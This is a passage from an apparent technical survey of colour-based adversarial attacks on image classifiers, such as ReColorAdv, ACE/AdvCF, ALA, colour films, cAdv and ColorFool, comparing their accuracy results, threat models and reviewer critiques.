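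Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that defences carry over between ReColorAdv and ℓ∞ attacks because both change pixels in place, whereas StAdv moves features around the image. Their results fit this reasoning, since the StAdv-trained classifier kept only 12.0% accuracy under ReColorAdv and 0.8% under ℓ∞. But the reasoning applies equally to both attacks, so it cannot explain why training against one protected much better against the other than the reverse.

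The sizes of the two threat models explain some of the asymmetry. An ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows every recolouring that changes no colour value by more than that amount, as well as a vast number of noise patterns that no smooth colour function could produce. Training against this bound makes a network more robust to all of these changes, and some of that robustness seems to extend to larger changes. Training on ReColorAdv makes the network more robust only to smooth colour changes and leaves it vulnerable to noise.

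The ℓ∞-trained classifier did better against ReColorAdv itself than the classifier trained on recoloured images, probably because those images were too easy. ReColorAdv's images tend to be only just misclassified, so a small change to the weights corrects them, and the next search can look for another colour function nearby. Mądry and colleagues' formula instead requires training on the worst image in the allowed set.

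The clean accuracies are consistent with this. The ReColorAdv-trained classifier was 88.7% accurate on unaltered images and the ℓ∞-trained one 84.8%, which suggests that training on recoloured images changed the network less. Later researchers obtained much higher accuracies by training on ReColorAdv, so 45.8% is not the most such training can achieve.

### Colour spaces against defended classifiers

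The choice of colour space mattered far more for classifiers with a defence. The undefended ResNet-32 was about 4 points more accurate under the RGB version of the attack than under the CIELUV version. For the ℓ∞-trained classifier the gap was almost 22 points, with accuracy of 77.0% under RGB and 55.4% under CIELUV. The TRADES classifier's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.6% under the RGB version and to 64.8% under the CIELUV version. All the attacks ran for 100 steps.

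When restricted to a smooth function of RGB, the attack did little damage to an ℓ∞-trained network, even though it could change each value by about 25, three times the usual ℓ∞ bound.

The CIELUV attack may be stronger because its cap allows uneven changes in RGB. In bright greens, a large rise in the blue value is a short distance in CIELUV, so the attack can sometimes move a channel much further than 25. It can also treat lightness separately from colour. Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that both attacks and defences need perceptually accurate models of colour. Their comparison supports this only in part, because the size of each cap affects the attack's strength and no RGB cap exactly matches a given CIELUV cap.

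The HSV, YPbPr and separate-channel variants were tested only against an undefended classifier. They came within a few points of the main versions there, so they are hard to rank. The comparison of RGB with CIELUV shows that such small differences are a poor guide to how attacks compare against a defended network.

### Why greyscale conversion failed

Laidlaw and Feizi tested whether discarding colour before classification defends against an attack that works by changing colours. They used two classifiers that convert every image to greyscale first, one trained normally and one adversarially trained on ReColorAdv. The table compares them with their colour counterparts at 100 steps.

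| Classifier | Clean | ReColorAdv (CIELUV) | ReColorAdv (RGB) | ℓ∞ | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, colour | 92.5 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Undefended, greyscale | 88.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Trained on ReColorAdv, colour | 88.7 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 |
| Trained on ReColorAdv, greyscale | 85.5 | 42.0 | 46.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Without adversarial training, converting images to greyscale raised accuracy by 1.6 points under the CIELUV attack but lowered it by 4.5 points on clean images. With adversarial training, the conversion lowered accuracy by 8.2 points under the attack and 3.2 points on clean images.

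Converting images to greyscale fails as a defence because recolouring also changes lightness. By the standard formulas for computer displays, raising L by 6, the cap in CIELUV, turns a middle grey of 128 into about 143. Greyscale conversion preserves this change of 15, which is nearly twice the usual ℓ∞ bound.

The attacker also keeps more control than a function of grey shades would allow, because the colour function acts before the image is converted to greyscale. For example, a common conversion formula, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, turns both a red of (200, 50, 50) and a green of (50, 130, 33) into a grey of 95. If the RGB attack raises all three values of the red by 25 and lowers all three values of the green by 25, the greys become 120 and 70. An attack that applied one function to the shades of the greyscale image could not separate the two areas, because it would give both the same new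 shade.

A greyscale classifier cannot use colour to distinguish, for example, a green frog from a brown bird of similar brightness. Laidlaw and Feizi report that converting images to greyscale lowered robustness to almost all the attacks they tried. One exception was ReColorAdv, under which the undefended classifier's accuracy was still only 6.0% in greyscale, compared with 4.4% in colour.

### Combining attacks

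The combinations lowered accuracy much more than recolouring alone. The table gives the 100-step accuracies for the classifiers that process images in colour. Each row is a classifier, named after the attack or attacks it was trained against.

| Trained on | Clean | ReColorAdv | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColorAdv + ℓ∞ | StAdv + ℓ∞ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
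| ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 50.2 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ℓ∞ | 84.8 | 55.4 | 32.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| StAdv | 82.2 | 12.0 | 0.8 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ReColorAdv + ℓ∞ | 88.5 | 25.4 | 21.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| StAdv + ℓ∞ | 82.0 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 26.3 | 17.4 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| All three | 88.9 | 22.6 | 18.0 | 6.2 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| TRADES | 84.2 | 64.8 | 53.8 | 30.9 | 29.0 | 11.6 | 8.1 |

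Adding ReColorAdv to the ℓ∞ attack lowered the TRADES classifier's accuracy from 53.8% to 29.0%, and the ℓ∞-trained classifier's from 32.2% to 12.7%. The attacker makes both kinds of change to the same image, so these are not union accuracies.

Some accuracies in the table must be too high. Each attack can leave the image unchanged, so a combination of attacks can produce every image that any one of them can. With a perfect search, adding an attack could therefore never raise the classifier's accuracy. Yet the classifier trained on all three attacks scored 6.2% under StAdv and 8.8% under StAdv with two more attacks added. The combined search must have missed images that StAdv found on its own, so the true accuracy under the combination is at most 6.2%. The same problem occurs with the classifier trained on ReColorAdv and ℓ∞, which scored 4.1% under StAdv and 7.9% under StAdv plus ℓ∞.

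Laidlaw and Feizi observe that combined attacks are weakened most by a short search, and suggest that this is because they have more parameters to adjust. The TRADES figures support the observation. Increasing the search from 100 to 300 steps reduced the number of images that survived ReColorAdv by about 9%, and the number that survived all three attacks combined by about 30%.

The number of parameters is a less convincing explanation. The CIELUV lattice has 49,152 parameters. For an image of 1,024 pixels, ℓ∞ noise adds 3,072 and StAdv, with a horizontal and a vertical shift for each pixel, adds 2,048. Together they increase the total by only about a tenth. It seems more likely that the attacks interfere with one another, since each change of tint alters which noise and shifts would work best.

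Training on combinations that included ReColorAdv also gave odd results. The classifier trained on ReColorAdv plus ℓ∞ and the one trained on all three attacks each did worse than the classifier trained on ℓ∞ alone against every single attack, including any it had trained on. They may have learned to defeat the particular 100-step search used in training instead of becoming more robust. That would explain their high clean accuracy and why they did better under some large combinations than under StAdv alone. Researchers returned to training on several attacks after 2019, with other methods.

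### How visible the combined changes are

A combined attack would be less useful if its images looked much worse, so Laidlaw and Feizi checked for this with LPIPS, using activations from AlexNet, an early image-classification network. They varied the bounds on ReColorAdv and on the ℓ∞ attack, and for each pair of bounds measured the classifier's error rate and the attacked images' LPIPS distance from the originals.

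Combining recolouring with noise raised the error rate a great deal but the LPIPS distance only slightly, and in some cases the distance fell. For a given error rate, the attack with the smallest LPIPS distance used both. Jordan and colleagues had earlier found the same for StAdv and ℓ∞ noise.

The distance can fall when tint and noise are combined because the attacker needs only enough change to cause an error. A faint tint and faint noise may be enough together, while either one alone would have to be stronger.

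LPIPS agrees with human judgement only part of the time, and its training distortions did not include colour functions optimised against a classifier. The experiment also covered only one pair of attacks, so it does not show how visible the changes are when StAdv is added to them, the combination that produced the lowest accuracies.

The paper's most persuasive pictures come from ImageNet, whose photographs are large enough to examine properly. Laidlaw and Feizi show ReColorAdv images that fooled an Inception-v4 classifier, beside the originals and a magnified picture of the difference. These are selected illustrations, and the paper gives no accuracy for any ImageNet classifier. The *ReColorAdv* code package has a script for attacking a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but its documentation gives no result either. All the accuracies above therefore come from 32×32-pixel images. Larger photographs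 constrain the colour function more, but the 2019 experiments do not measure how much this weakens the attack.

### The reviewers' objection

The NeurIPS reviewers of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper doubted that ReColorAdv was strong enough to matter. One argued that it was weaker than the ℓ∞ attack, that StAdv with ℓ∞ was usually stronger than ReColorAdv with ℓ∞, and that adding ReColorAdv to StAdv and ℓ∞ made almost no difference, so it seemed to bring "little benefit". Another reviewer also called it much weaker than existing attacks, but thought that its less noticeable changes and its use in combinations might make up for that.

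The figures in the paper's first version support the objection. The TRADES classifier was 72.8% accurate under ReColorAdv and 53.7% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack. Adding ReColorAdv to the combination of StAdv and ℓ∞ lowered its accuracy from 11.1% to 10.1%, and the addition lowered no classifier's accuracy by more than 1.6 points.

Laidlaw and Feizi replied that they had found an error in the projection step for colour spaces other than RGB, and that correcting it made the attack stronger. They also reran every attack with 300 steps. With both changes, the three attacks together cut an adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to 3.6%, which they described as less than half the figure for the previous best combination.

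The TRADES results show how much each change contributed:

| Attack on the TRADES classifier | First version, 100 steps | Corrected, 100 steps | Corrected, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 72.8 | 64.8 | 59.2 |
| All three combined | 10.1 | 8.1 | 5.7 |

The correction had a larger effect than the extra steps for ReColorAdv alone, but a slightly smaller one for the combination. The error did not affect the RGB version, which left the classifier at 81.6% accuracy before and after the correction.

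The second reviewer wrote that the reply had settled the question of strength, and a third raised the score of Laidlaw and Feizi's paper. The meta-reviewer, who summarised the reviews for the conference, also considered the concern answered and asked for the new experiments to be included in the final version. The reviewer who had set out the three-step case accepted the clarifications but left the score unchanged, and still wanted to see functional attacks other than recolouring.

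The objection still partly holds under the corrected table. ReColorAdv is still weaker than the ℓ∞ attack on every classifier, at least with the caps that Laidlaw and Feizi chose. StAdv combined with ℓ∞ still beats ReColorAdv combined with ℓ∞ on six of the eight defended classifiers. The third step of the objection is weaker than before, because adding ReColorAdv to the other two attacks now lowers the TRADES classifier's accuracy from 11.6% to 8.1%, which means it mislabels about three in ten of the images it had still labelled correctly.

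The headline figure of 3.6% is weaker evidence than it looks. It presumably belongs to the classifier trained on all three attacks, since the first version claimed a record with that classifier's 8.5%. If so, the corrected 100-step score was 8.8%, but StAdv, an older attack, had already brought the same classifier down to 6.2% on its own. Half of the fall from 8.8% to 3.6% therefore only matches StAdv's result.

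The comparison with ℓ∞ alone is a better answer to the reviewers. Adding recolouring to ℓ∞ noise made the TRADES classifier mislabel nearly half of the images it had still labelled correctly under the noise alone, and by the LPIPS measure the combined changes need not look much worse. An attack that is weaker than ℓ∞ by itself can therefore still expose errors that ℓ∞ testing misses.

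## Hue shifts and colour curves: recolouring with few parameters

ReColorAdv's colour function has tens of thousands of parameters. Other attacks also apply one function to every pixel, but use between two and about two hundred parameters. They make up for the lost flexibility with much larger colour changes, so most are designed to produce images that look unsuspicious even if a viewer can tell them from the originals.

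### One hue shift and one saturation shift

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, introduced what Fazlija and colleagues call the first unrestricted attack based on colour. They began from the "shape bias" of human vision: people name an object by its shape more than by its colour, so a blue frog is still a frog. Their attack converts an image to HSV, turns every pixel's hue round the colour wheel by the same amount, adds the same amount to every saturation and leaves value alone. With all three coordinates running from 0 to 1, the colour function is

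$$f(h, s, v) = \big((h + \delta_H) \bmod 1,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(s + \delta_S, 0, 1),\;\; v\big)$$

This is a functional attack with two parameters, and it has no cap on the change of hue.

The search makes up to 1,000 random trials. On trial i, counting from 0, it draws δ_H from the whole colour wheel and δ_S from the range −i/1000 to i/1000, and it stops at the first image that the classifier mislabels. The first trial therefore changes only the hue. Large saturation shifts, which make a picture look washed out or garish, become possible only if the early trials fail. The attacker needs only the classifier's label for each trial, not its gradients.

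Hosseini and Poovendran tested three classifiers on CIFAR-10. Two were versions of VGG16, a standard 16-layer network. Accuracies are percentages.

| Classifier | Clean images | Hue and saturation shifts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6 | 5.7 |
| Mądry and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network | 87.3 | 8.4 |
| VGG16, also trained on randomly shifted images | 89.9 | 69.1 |

A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary VGG16 on more than 14% of images. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the search succeeded 35.4% of the time, or for about three of the nine wrong labels on an average image.

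The ℓ∞-trained network did far worse here than Laidlaw and Feizi's ℓ∞-trained classifier, which kept 50.6% accuracy against ReColorAdv. The networks differ, but the size of the colour changes probably explains most of the gap. ReColorAdv has 49,152 parameters but limits how far it can shift colours, while this attack has only two parameters and no such limit. A half-turn of the colour wheel, for example, turns pure red into cyan and changes all three RGB values by 255.

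The third classifier reached 69.1% by training on random shifts, with no search for harmful ones. The shifts have only two parameters, so random draws cover most of the possible variation. Hosseini and Poovendran warned that the network would probably remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve an image's meaning.

A hue shift can make light areas dark even when it holds value constant, because colours with the same value can differ in brightness. Pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), and pure blue, (0, 0, 255), have the same value, but the common greyscale formula converts them to 226 and 29.

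The saturation shift can also separate colours that looked the same. Raising saturation by 0.5 turns the near-grey (128, 128, 127), a very faint yellow, into the olive (128, 128, 63). It turns (127, 128, 128), a very faint cyan, into the teal (63, 128, 128). ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty is meant to discourage such splits. Zhao and colleagues judged the hue-shifted images visually unacceptable because nothing constrains the transformation. Fazlija and colleagues later had people rate the hue-shifted images.

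### A curve for each channel

Photo-editing programs let a user draw a curve that assigns a new value to every old value of a colour channel. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned this tool into an attack, abbreviated ACE. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and make the curve a straight line on each. The parameter θᵢ is the amount by which the curve rises over piece i. For a value x in piece k,

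$$F_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \theta_i + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\,\theta_k, \qquad 0 \le \theta_i \le 1, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{K} \theta_i = 1$$

The sum is the curve's height at the start of the piece, and the other term adds the rise from there to x. If every θᵢ equals 1/K, the curve is the diagonal, so the image stays the same.

Take the purple pixel (153, 51, 204) again, which is (0.6, 0.2, 0.8) on the scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that the search has arrived at these four-piece curves:

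| Channel | Old value | Piece | θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, θ₄ | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 3 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Green | 0.2 | 1 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Blue | 0.8 | 4 | 0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 | 0.84 |

The pixel becomes about (163, 31, 214), a more vivid purple. The curves start at 0 and end at 1, so pure black and pure white never change. They also never fall, so a higher value within a channel cannot end up below a lower one.

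The conference paper on ACE gives K parameters in total, which would fit one curve shared by all three channels, but the journal version processes the channels independently. The green skies that Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, list among ACE's possible results also suggest separate curves. A shared rising curve could not turn a blue sky green, because it keeps a pixel's three values in the same order.

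ACE looks for the curves that minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}}(F_\theta(x)) + \lambda \sum_i \left(\theta_i - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

where L_adv is a margin between logits like the one in ReColorAdv. The second term holds the curves near the diagonal. Zhao and colleagues chose K = 64 and λ = 5, and found that removing the penalty produced unrealistic colours.

In the example above, the penalty for the three curves is 5 × 0.045, or about 0.23 in the units of the logits. It would be sixteen times smaller if the attack stored the same curves in 64 pieces. The slope of piece i is Kθᵢ, so the penalty equals λ/K times the average squared difference between the slope and 1, and it weakens as K grows. Zhao and colleagues observed that ACE succeeds slightly more often with more pieces and attributed this to finer control of colour. With λ held constant, the weaker penalty could explain some of the gain.

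With full access to each of five ImageNet classifiers, the attack had success rates from 93.2% on Inception-v3 to 99.9% on AlexNet. Randomly sampling the same parameters instead of using gradients was less successful, and its success rate fell as K increased. Random search suits a hue shift, which has only two parameters, but it rarely finds a harmful combination when there are dozens.

### From a penalty to explicit bounds

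In the journal version, Zhao and colleagues redesigned the attack and renamed it Adversarial Color Filter, or AdvCF. They dropped the penalty, kept every θᵢ between 1/K and ε/K, and divided by the sum of the parameters so that the curve still ends at 1:

$$F_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_i \theta_i}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\theta_i + \big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\theta_k\right]$$

The steepest piece of a curve can then be at most ε times as steep as the shallowest. Unlike a soft penalty, this limit does not depend on K or on the scale of a classifier's logits. Zhao and colleagues found that ReColorAdv lacked an explicit space of colour changes, which this limit provides. Their attack succeeded more often as they loosened the limit.

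The bound is explicit but loose. A value moves furthest when every piece below it is as steep as possible and every piece above it as shallow as possible. A little calculus puts the largest possible shift at about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon}-1}{\sqrt{\epsilon}+1}$$

With ε = 16, the setting for ImageNet, a channel value can change by up to 0.6 on a 0–1 scale, which is enough to go from 51 to 204 on the 0–255 scale. ReColorAdv caps the change in RGB at 0.1. Zhao and colleagues argue that the bound need not be tight because a curve keeps colours uniform even when the changes are large.

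They also made the attack imitate two Instagram filters by penalising distance from the filtered image. The filters alone lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. Curves that imitated the same filters but were also optimised against the classifier lowered it to 8.7% and 8.5%, so most of the drop came from the optimisation rather than the style.

On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues trained one network on AdvCF images, with ε = 8, and another on ℓ∞ noise. Accuracies are percentages.

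| Attack | Undefended | Trained on ℓ∞ | Trained on AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 7.8 | 49.6 | 5.5 |
| AdvCF | 7.1 | 16.5 | 54.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.2 | 20.1 | 8.5 |

Training on one functional colour attack gave little protection against another. The threat models of AdvCF and ReColorAdv overlap, but neither contains the other, because AdvCF allows larger changes while ReColorAdv can treat neighbouring colours differently. As in Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, ℓ∞ training helped more against ReColorAdv. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that ReColorAdv's changes are more localised than those of a colour curve.

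### Comparisons with ReColorAdv

Zhao and colleagues first compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They made the adversarial images using Inception-v3 and tested whether they transferred to four other networks. They ran ReColorAdv at about its original strength and again with a cap roughly three times as large. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last column gives the largest change to any RGB value on a scale from 0 to 255.

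| Attack | Inception-v3 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, cap 16/255 | 79.3 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 64 |
| ReColorAdv, cap 51/255 | 89.2 | 31.2 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 97 |
| ACE | 93.2 | 41.1 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 46 |

ACE fooled more classifiers, and fooled them more often, than either version. The comparison with the weaker version is uneven, though, because ACE changed the images more than twice as much in ℓ2 distance. The stronger version changed them slightly more than ACE did, and ACE's lead over it in transfer was small except on AlexNet.

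A cap of 16 allowed a change of 64, so the cap must have applied in a colour space other than RGB, presumably CIELUV. This supports the suspicion that ReColorAdv's perceptual cap lets some RGB values change much more than the RGB version would.

For the journal version, Zhao and colleagues tuned each attack until transfer was roughly equal. ReColorAdv needed a CIELUV cap of 0.18, three times its original value. With these settings, ReColorAdv fooled Inception-v3 on 90.0% of images and AdvCF fooled it on 88.7%. Crowdworkers then saw each original image above the two attacks' versions and chose the version more acceptable to share on social media. They chose ReColorAdv's 67.1% of the time. In the conference paper, the researchers had judged from examples that ACE's images looked better than ReColorAdv's. The later study is stronger evidence, although it tested AdvCF, the redesigned version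 of ACE.

### What separate channels lose

With separate curves, a pixel's new green value depends only on its old green value. Suppose a photograph shows grass with RGB values of (90, 140, 60) beside a grey road of (140, 140, 140). If the green curve lowers 140 to 120 to dull the grass, the road becomes (140, 120, 140), a faint purple. To keep the road grey, the red and blue curves must also lower 140 to 120, which darkens everything else with a red or blue value of 140. ReColorAdv's lattice can change the grass without changing the road.

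ACE's success rates and Laidlaw and Feizi's separate-channel test both suggest that this restriction only slightly reduces attack success against undefended classifiers. It is more likely to harm the image's appearance, since an attacker who changes one colour must accept side effects on others.

The crowdworkers' preference for ReColorAdv fits this account but does not prove it, because the attacks also use different colour spaces. Zhao and colleagues attribute the preference to ReColorAdv limiting colour more tightly than lightness. That explanation fails if the CIELUV cap on colour is 12 instead of 3, and it is still unclear which value is correct.

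One remedy is to use different curves for different objects. In an extension of ACE, Zhao and colleagues used a segmentation program to separate a cat from its blanket and allowed larger changes to the blanket, which could plausibly be any colour. *RetouchUAA* (2023) goes further and optimises a sequence of photo-retouching steps for each area. With both methods, pixels that had the same colour in the original image can end up with different colours.

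### Learned filters and lightness curves

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, trained a neural network to imitate an ordinary image filter while fooling a classifier. Their attack, FilterFool, can imitate gamma correction (raising each value to a fixed power), a logarithmic curve that brightens dark areas, or detail enhancement. One part of the training loss compares the network's changes with the real filter's, value by value and in their local structure. The other pushes the classifier towards a label from a different group. Shamsabadi and colleagues sort ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, one of which holds 130 kinds of dog, so mistaking one breed for another does not count as a success.

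FilterFool imitates gamma correction and the logarithmic curve, which change each pixel according to its value alone. However, its convolutional network computes each change from a patch of surrounding pixels, so two pixels of the same colour can receive different changes. This puts the attack outside the functional threat model, even when its images look like the output of a simple curve.

The Adversarial Lightness Attack (ALA) of Huang and colleagues converts the image to Lab and applies a single 64-piece curve to the lightness coordinate, leaving the two colour coordinates unchanged. Huang and colleagues reason that people readily accept unusual lighting but notice unnatural colours, such as a purple river.

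An ordinary rising curve fooled ResNet-50 on 84.3% of images. Letting the curve fall as well as rise, so that some light areas become darker than some dark ones, increased this to 94.2%. Adding random starting curves raised it to 99.0%, but the images looked unnatural. Huang and colleagues then kept lightness within the range of the original image and discouraged flat stretches in the curve, which merge different shades into one. The final version fooled the model on 97.5% of images.

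They compared ALA with ACE and FilterFool on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. These figures are for images made against ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success (%) | Transfer to VGG19 (%) | LPIPS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 96.8 | 61.7 | 0.297 |
| FilterFool | 100.0 | 43.8 | 0.111 |
| ALA | 97.5 | 44.1 | 0.124 |

ACE transferred best but also changed the images most, so the ranking may reflect the size of the changes more than the kind of function. FilterFool matched ALA on both measures but needed more than 100 hours of computing, while ALA needed about 5.

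Transfer rates for the same attack can also vary widely between papers. Zhao and colleagues measured 15.8% for ACE from ResNet-50 to VGG19, a quarter of the rate Huang and colleagues later reported. Faint pixel noise transferred at only 4.8% in the later test, so the mistakes VGG19 makes without an attack cannot explain the difference. Huang and colleagues may have run ACE with larger colour changes.

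### Rearranged lights and coloured film

Laidlaw and Feizi suggested in 2019, without testing the idea, that large, uniform changes might suit physical attacks because a camera's surroundings can obscure small changes to individual pixels.

Huang and colleagues also tested ALA with physical lighting. They photographed each of 50 objects, used a 16-piece version of ALA to make an adversarial image, arranged lamps so that the scene resembled that image and photographed the object again. The new photographs fooled ResNet-50 for 40 of the objects. Huang and colleagues did not compare this with arbitrary lighting changes, which might also fool the classifier fairly often. Moving a lamp also changes shadows, which depend on position, so the physical scene only approximates a lightness curve.

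Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Color Film*, placed printed transparent film in front of a camera lens. (They too abbreviate their attack to AdvCF.) Four numbers describe a film: the red, green and blue of its colour c, and its intensity I, which is higher for less transparent film. Hu and Shi do not print the formula they use to simulate it, but the natural choice is a weighted average:

$$f(x) = (1 - I)\,x + I\,c$$

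In this model, a film of intensity 0.5 halves the contrast between any two colours, which fits Hu and Shi's remark that their images look hazy or out of focus.

The attack chooses a film by writing its four numbers as 26 binary digits and running a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best candidates from each round. The search requires only the classifier's confidence in the correct label. In simulation, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 95.9% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Stronger films succeeded more often. When intensity was fixed, the success rate was 15.8% at 0.1, 54.6% at 0.4 and 92.4% at 0.7.

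For the physical tests, Hu and Shi photographed objects through printed films with an iPhone 6s. The attack succeeded in 80.8% of 26 indoor cases and 86.7% of 105 outdoor cases. The outdoor cases covered only a black swan, a rubbish bin and a street sign. Photographs of a stop sign fooled the classifier 85.2% of the time from the front, 77.8% at 30 degrees and 85.2% at 45 degrees.

These films were chosen for particular scenes, but a film on a car's camera would stay in place as the scene changed. In a simulation more relevant to that case, Hu and Shi applied 27 fixed colours at intensity 0.4 to 50,000 images, without tuning them to individual images. The most harmful colour, magenta, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.8% to 49.3%.

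As a defence, they trained a ResNet-50 on these filmed images and reported over 95% accuracy on them. This is higher than the original network's accuracy on the clean versions, so the test images may have overlapped with the training images.

The results partly support the 2019 suggestion. The success rate through a real lens was within about 15 points of the rate in simulation, so a broad tint survives printing and photography fairly well. But Hu and Shi did not test pixel noise through the same camera, which is the comparison the suggestion calls for, or photograph the objects through unoptimised films of equal density. Their films also change images visibly and by far more than ReColorAdv's caps allow. A film tints the whole scene and cannot lighten the reds while leaving the greens alone, so the results support crude physical recolouring but are not evidence for the finer functions that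 ReColorAdv learns.

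## Recolouring by region: cAdv, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a green jacket standing on grass, and the jacket and the grass both have the RGB values (90, 140, 60). An attack that applies a single colour function to every pixel, such as ReColorAdv, has to recolour them identically.

Three attacks from 2019 to 2022 choose a picture's new colours based on its content. Two of them, cAdv and ColorFool, can recolour different regions, such as grass and a jacket, in different ways. The third, Natural Color Fool, also starts by dividing the picture into regions, but it then applies one function to every pixel. It still transfers better to other models than cAdv and ColorFool do in most tests.

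### cAdv: steering a colourisation network

A colourisation network adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The one in cAdv takes the Lab lightness of every pixel, a few colour hints, and a mask that marks where the hints apply. It outputs the two colour coordinates, a and b, for every pixel. In ordinary use, someone can click on a jacket in an old photograph and choose red, and the network can colour the whole jacket red.

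Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, turned such a network into an attack. They discard a photograph's colours and search for hints H and a mask M that make the network repaint it in colours that fool the classifier:

$$(M^*, H^*) = \arg\min_{M,\,H} \; J\big(F(C(X_L, H, M)),\, t\big)$$

Here X_L is the lightness of the photograph, C is the colourisation network, F is the classifier and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The loss J falls as the classifier gives more weight to t. The attack runs as follows:

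1. Blur the photograph's a and b values slightly and sort its pixels into eight clusters by colour.
2. Use the colourisation network to estimate how likely each possible colour is at each pixel. From these probabilities, calculate the entropy, which is low where one colour is much likelier than the rest.
3. Take the k clusters with the lowest average entropy and place 50 hints in them, each with the photograph's true colour at that point.
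4. Adjust the hints and the mask together until the classifier gives the label t and its confidence has nearly stopped changing.

The third step is meant to keep colours plausible. Grass is nearly always green, so its entropy is low and it receives hints, while a jacket could be any colour. In the example, the jacket falls into the same cluster as the grass because the clusters depend on colour, not objects. But the grass covers more of the picture and would receive most of the hints, so cAdv could still paint the jacket red. The search can also change the hints, which are only starting values.

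More hints, or hints in more clusters, bring the colours closer to the original but limit how much the attack can change them. Bhattad and colleagues chose 50 hints in four clusters. With 500 hints the images often looked unrealistic, because it was hard for the search to match the hints and fool the classifier at once.

The attack needs full access to the classifier because it calculates gradients through both networks. Bhattad and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs from ten classes. It produced the chosen wrong label for 99.8% of images on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and for all of them on VGG19. Images made against ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121 28.6% of the time and VGG19 31.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% and 8.9% for StAdv. The colour changes were large. On average, the most altered value in an image moved by 0.448 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 114 out of 255.

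The next table gives the percentage of adversarial images that still succeeded against various defences. The attacker made all the images using an undefended ResNet-50 as the target. The iterative ℓ∞ attack is closely related to PGD.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | 4-bit colour | 3×3 smoothing | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative ℓ∞ | 100 | 12.7 | 28.6 | 21.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
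| StAdv | 100 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| cAdv, hints in 1 cluster | 100 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| cAdv, hints in 4 clusters | 99.8 | 42.6 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| cAdv, hints in 8 clusters | 99.8 | 38.2 | 36.6 | 37.7 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

JPEG compression and smoothing remove fine noise but leave broad areas of colour unchanged, which probably explains cAdv's advantage. With 5-bit colour, cAdv did worse than the iterative attack, as 69.7% of its images still succeeded compared with 86.7% of the iterative attack's.

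Bhattad and colleagues also conclude that cAdv is robust to adversarial training, but their ResNet-152 results give little support for this. The four-cluster images fooled the adversarially trained network 12.5% of the time and the ordinary one 14.1%. The images transferred poorly to both networks, and adversarial training made little difference. A proper test would run cAdv directly against the adversarially trained network.

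### ColorFool: rules for people, plants, sky and water

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) replaced the colourisation network with rules about which objects may change colour. The attack needs only the classifier's label for each trial image.

A segmentation network, trained on the ADE20K collection of labelled scenes, first assigns each pixel to one of 150 kinds of region. ColorFool treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive, because viewers notice when their colours are wrong. It then adds a random shift to the a and b values of each region and leaves lightness alone. On trial n of at most N, the change is

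$$(L, a, b) \to \Big(L,\;\; a + \tfrac{n}{N}s_a,\;\; b + \tfrac{n}{N}s_b\Big)$$

The early trials therefore make small changes, and the search stops at the first image that the classifier mislabels. The rules for drawing the shifts are these:

| Region | Permitted colours |
|---|---|
| Person | No change |
| Vegetation | Between green and yellow |
| Sky and water | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | Any colour |

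The limits depend on the colours already in the region. If the a values of the grass run from −45 to −10, s_a can be anything from −83 to 10, so that at full strength the greenest pixel stays at or above −128 and the least green at or below 0.

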